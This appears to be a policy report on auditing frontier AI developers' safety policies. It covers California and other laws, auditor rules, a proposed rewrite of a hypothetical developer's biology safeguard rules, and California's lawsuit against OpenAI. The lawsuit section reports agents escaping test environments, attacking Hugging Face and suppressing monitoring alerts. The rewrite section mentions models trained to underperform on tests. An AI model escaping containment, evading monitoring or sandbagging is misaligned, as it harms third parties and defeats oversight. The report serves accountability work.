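| Anthropic drops the ASL-4 promise | 2.2 at the release of Opus 4; the version during training is unconfirmed | Board | Possibly, depending on when training passed the ASL-3 trigger |
| Anthropic narrows its insider protections | 2.2, about a week old at the release of Opus 4 | Board | Possibly, depending on whether its security met the old standard |
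| OpenAI stops requiring fine-tuned tests | April 2025 framework, for later models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; the first model released without such tests would be the one to check |
| Anthropic drops the general pause commitment | 3.0, on the first day staff used Mythos | Board | Possibly, depending on whether it could have ruled out the old thresholds |

A verdict of "compliant" alone would leave out the answer to the third question. An auditor could instead write that Tarn complied with the policy in force on 12 April but would not have complied with the previous version, which Tarn replaced on 29 March, two days after receiving Tarn-2's test results.

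## Laws and audit standards that limit discretion

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to publish its safety policy, follow it, give notice of changes, and avoid misleading statements about its risks or its compliance. Other governments have adopted or proposed their own rules.

| Measure | What someone can check | Who checks | Status in November 2026 |
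|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Whether a developer followed its published policy and described its compliance honestly | Attorney General | In force |
| SB 813, California | Whether a system meets an approved verifier's standards, if the developer wants a review | Private verifiers approved by the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AB 1405, California | Whether auditors are registered, independent and thorough in their reports | Government Operations Agency | Registration compulsory from 2029 |
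| SB 315, Illinois | What independent auditors find each year | Independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Whether a developer published a safety policy and reported serious incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Code of Practice, European Union | Whether qualified outsiders evaluated a model | The European Commission's AI Office | Open to companies that choose to sign |
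| FRONTIER Act, United States | How the largest developers manage risk | Licensed private verifiers who report to federal overseers | Proposed |
| White House accord | Whether a company has internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody with power to enforce it | Voluntary |

President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, but it could get into legal trouble if it falsely told customers it had kept its promises.

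The European Code is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist.

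Several US states are trying out private verifiers. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five under a pilot scheme, and that their certification will help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. Federal legislators were still debating a bill on independent security audits in mid-November, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

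### Why a vague promise is safer for the company

SB 53 requires each developer to follow a policy that it writes itself. Suppose a developer called Tarn promises never to release a model that scores above 70% on its biology questions unless the model has a misuse filter, while a rival promises only to apply the safeguards it considers appropriate. Both then release models that score 73% and have no filter. Tarn has broken its policy and therefore the law, but the rival has probably broken neither, even if its model is just as dangerous.

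A cautious lawyer would advise Tarn to copy its rival's wording at the next revision. The phrase "as appropriate" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly reduces the company's legal risk, though that doesn't prove OpenAI chose the phrase because of the law.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements has a similar weakness, because it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that says it complied with an unclear rule can usually point to some reasonable reading under which it did. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a dispute over how to read such a rule.

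The duty to give notice of changes doesn't stop a developer from weakening a rule just before a release. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. If Tarn raised its warning score on Monday and released Tarn-2 on Tuesday, critics might not learn about the change for four weeks.

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General's office can seek. OpenAI's reported revenue in August 2026 was about $1 million every 13 minutes. A single fine would therefore do little to discourage a profitable release, although the publicity might discourage one.

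A law can make vagueness less advantageous by requiring a minimum level of precision. The European Code requires signatories to define their risk levels in measurable terms, but this won't have much effect unless regulators reject wording like "substantial capability uplift", which OpenAI uses in cyber levels that are meant to be measurable.

### California's rules for auditors

SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the people who check AI companies. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. But from 2029, a developer that commissions an audit of its compliance with state law will have to use a registered auditor under AB 1405. Because a state law, SB 53, requires developers to follow their published policies, an audit of compliance with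 those policies would seem to fall under this rule.

The auditor must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards, how the company should fix any deficiencies, and what limits the audit had. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. These rules would make it harder for a company to present a narrow model test as proof that it complied with its whole policy.

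AB 1405 also bars auditors from taking on an audit if they have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and from evaluating their own earlier work. They can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company within the previous 12 months.

These rules could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators. METR has advised developers on their safety policies, so it might not be allowed to audit compliance with provisions it helped to write. Accenture does a lot of business with Anthropic, which could make it less objective. But neither law stops developers from choosing and paying their auditors.

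SB 813 creates an optional, higher status for auditors, the Independent Verification Organization. To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks, and it must then report its methods and funding to the state every year. The California Assembly, in an analysis written before the final amendments, called them "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system goes beyond minimum legal requirements. They could therefore review whether a company's policy is adequate as well as whether the company followed it.

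Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. This gives developers a reason to commission an audit, but it also makes a favourable verdict more valuable to them. If a developer faced a $400 million claim and a favourable audit reduced its expected payout by 5% of that amount, the audit would be worth $20 million. The developer could then gain by paying several auditors and using the most lenient audit, unless it had to disclose all of them.

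On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to speed up the scheme. They must publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and having them check safety policies and risk assessments. Such checks, if compulsory, would close part of the gap in SB 53, because the Attorney General could learn of a breach without relying on leaks, complaints or the company's own reports.

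### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The title of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still raise SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include violations of other statutes.

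According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta makes two claims. In the first, he alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In the second, he argues that unsafe testing endangers a considerable number of people, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value.

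The alleged gap between what OpenAI told the public and what it did is central to the case:

| OpenAI's assurance, as Bonta describes it | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It conducted tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment |
| It had robust monitoring | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
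| Its test environments were strong enough to contain the models | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments |

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but his opening allegations don't identify those policies. They may include confidential procedures as well as the published Preparedness Framework. The allegation adds little evidence on whether OpenAI departed from its published policy, at least until the state identifies the rule.

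According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had also reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Bonta disputes the last point, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. In his statement,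 Pusateri didn't address whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate. Other companies may have the same problem, but that is a weak answer to a claim about what OpenAI told the public.

Bonta wants a court to order safer testing, make the defendants surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalise each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

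No court had ruled on the claims by 22 November, when Bonta discussed the suit in a newsletter (Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). Four non-profits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, so a court may also consider similar claims against other companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

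The claim about misleading statements avoids some of the difficulty of enforcing a vague policy, because the court doesn't have to decide what "appropriate" safeguards are if OpenAI said it was constantly watching its tests and the logs show that nobody was. The state can also ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over records that it could keep from an outside evaluator. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and can take years. And if OpenAI loses because its assurances were too specific, other developers may give fewer of them.

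### Compliance reviews before anyone sues

A compliance review could find a departure from policy much earlier. Homewood and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own safety policies, and note that Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to such reviews by 2025. They set out options for who does the review, what the reviewer sees, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what the company publishes, how it responds, and when reviews happen.

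The choice of information largely determines which breaches a reviewer can find. For each kind of information, the last column gives a question from a real case that it could help answer.

| Kind of information | Examples | Question it could help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public documents, organisation charts | Did xAI release Grok Code Fast 1 above its own honesty limit? |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | When did OpenAI specify its standards for a Critical model? |
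| Operational | Staff interviews, outside inquiries | Had anyone at Anthropic already judged Claude Mythos significantly riskier than its public models? |
| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | Were Anthropic's bioweapon filters running on its contractors' platforms? |

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess compliance. A reviewer can use the policy as written, translate it into specific controls and check each one, or translate it into processes and judge how well developed each one is. Suppose Tarn's policy requires regular testing. One control might require the logs to include a full round of tests at least every 183 days. A reviewer assessing the process would instead check whether someone is responsible for scheduling the tests and what happens if that person leaves. Controls are better for proving a past breach, but assessing processes may help to predict future breaches.

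They also suggest three levels of ambition. In the least ambitious review, one of the four largest accounting firms reads structural documents and uses the policy's own wording. The company announces that a review took place and doesn't delay any release because of it. Readers would learn almost nothing from the announcement, since it would be the same whether Tarn passed or failed.

In the most ambitious version, accountants and subject experts review the company every 12 months, using all four kinds of information and a detailed list of controls. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. This review would have a good chance of finding the more serious lapses, but it would take far more staff time and expose more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between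 2000 and 2020. They think precautions from other sensitive industries can reduce this risk.

Employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers, but only if they feel safe. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026, partly over how they communicated with outsiders, will make this harder. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear guidance on what confidentiality agreements allow.

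Legal risk could also discourage a company from commissioning a review. If a reviewer tells Tarn about a danger and Tarn does nothing, the report may help someone prove negligence in court. SB 813, however, encourages audits by making them relevant to a company's defence. A company that expects to pass therefore has more reason to ask for an audit than one that suspects it will fail, which is another argument for making audits compulsory.

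### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report that Tarn followed its policy, even if one spent a week reading documents Tarn chose and the other spent six months searching Tarn's systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can provide | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Equal to the best current practice, and proposed as the starting point for frontier AI generally |
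| AAL-2 | A broader assessment of risk across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More assurance than AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough assurance to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The arrangements that began in late 2026 don't match these levels exactly. METR's team at Anthropic has employee-like access and may report on the company's practices, which resembles AAL-2. Apollo's work at OpenAI covers four claims and depends on a list of approved staff, so it seems closer to AAL-1. Neither METR nor Apollo could rule out that the company was hiding something important, because the developer still decides what some of the evaluators can see.

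An AAL measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how demanding the developer's policy is. An AAL-4 audit of a policy that promises "appropriate" safeguards would give near certainty that Tarn had kept a promise that committed it to very little. Laws that specify an assurance level would therefore also need to set standards for the policy.

### Rewriting a requirement so that someone can audit it

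Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with conditions that trigger a definite action. For example, Anthropic's policy allowed it to seek outside expert input before making a final decision about a model's capabilities. They suggest that the policy state when Anthropic must seek this input.

Tarn's rule requiring stronger safeguards for a model that gives a novice "substantial help" with a biological weapon needs more work. An auditor would have to decide what "substantial" means, and Tarn could reasonably object to the answer. Tarn could replace the rule with these five before it trains its next model:

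1. **Evidence.** At least 20 business days before release, staff from outside the product teams test the version that Tarn plans to release. They run the biology questions without tools, then with web search and ten attempts per question. Three outside biologists read the transcripts, and each states in writing whether the model would get a novice past a step where novices usually fail. The board's safety committee chooses the biologists before testing begins.
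2. **Cut-off.** The safeguards apply if the model scores at least 70% under either condition, or if two of the three biologists answer yes. A missing test or answer counts as a yes.
3. **Decision-maker.** The head of safety signs the finding. Only the board committee can reverse it, by a written vote before release.
4. **Dissent.** Anyone who took part can attach a signed objection, which the committee receives unedited. Tarn publishes the number of objections and a summary of the reasons.
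5. **Changes.** Tarn can weaken these rules only for models that it has not yet begun to train.

Tarn-2's score with tools would have been enough to trigger the safeguards under the new rules, and so would the opinions of two of the three biologists. Under the old rule, Tarn could have sided with the third biologist and decided that the help was not substantial.

An auditor could check most of this without knowing any biology. The auditor would confirm that Tarn tested the same version it released, compare the dates, count the written answers, and look for the signature and any objections. If the chief executive had pressed for an early launch, the vote would show whether the committee gave way.

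The biologists would still use their judgement, but each would have to record an opinion before knowing what the others or the executives wanted. The number of yes answers required sets the balance between missing a dangerous model and objecting to a harmless one. Suppose each biologist independently has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless one.

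| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One yes is enough | 97% | 27% |
| Two of three must say yes | 78% | 3% |

Tarn's threshold of two yes answers would let through about one in five dangerous models that scored below 70%. A company or regulator that found this unacceptable could require only one yes answer and accept many more unnecessary delays. Either threshold is easier to criticise than the word "substantial", because Tarn must set the threshold before knowing which model it will affect.

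The new rules also have gaps. "Stronger safeguards" needs a similar rewrite, including which platforms the filter must cover and how long it must resist skilled testers. Tarn could also get around the rules by choosing biologists known to be hard to alarm, or by training the model to do badly on the questions.

### Box-ticking and repeat checks

A company can follow every rule on an auditor's list and still release a dangerous model. If Tarn-3 could help with a step that the biology questions don't cover, and the biologists missed this, Tarn could comply with all five rules without applying the safeguards. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria and change the scope of their work when they find something unexpected, instead of only confirming the tests the company chose.

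This gives some discretion back to auditors, including lenient ones. One solution is for auditors to give separate verdicts on whether the company followed the rule and whether the rule was adequate. Homewood and colleagues add that a reviewer might declare that there isn't enough information to determine compliance, which would be particularly useful for vague requirements. If a law required Tarn to rewrite any rule that received this verdict, vague wording would be a less reliable defence.

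Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding remains valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also propose automated monitoring of things that change quickly, periodic reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, and new reviews after major releases or incidents.

If a fault lasts a month, an annual check has about a one in twelve chance of falling while it is present, and quarterly checks have about a one in three chance. An auditor may find traces of the fault later, but not if it also turned off logging, as happened on the platforms of Anthropic's contractors. A daily automated test that sent each of those platforms a forbidden question would probably have revealed the missing filters within a day, and would have cost very little.

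Brundage and colleagues recommend that a non-profit oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality.

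California's registry will provide only some of this oversight. The state agency can investigate alleged violations and remove an auditor from the registry, but someone would first have to suspect a problem. Gujarat's pollution regulator had a similar power, and auditors there still invented readings.

The agency could adapt Gujarat's re-checks by having a second team repeat the factual checks on a random sample of completed audits each year. The second team could use the documents that AB 1405 requires auditors to keep, but it would also need access to the developer's records to find evidence that the first auditor never asked for.
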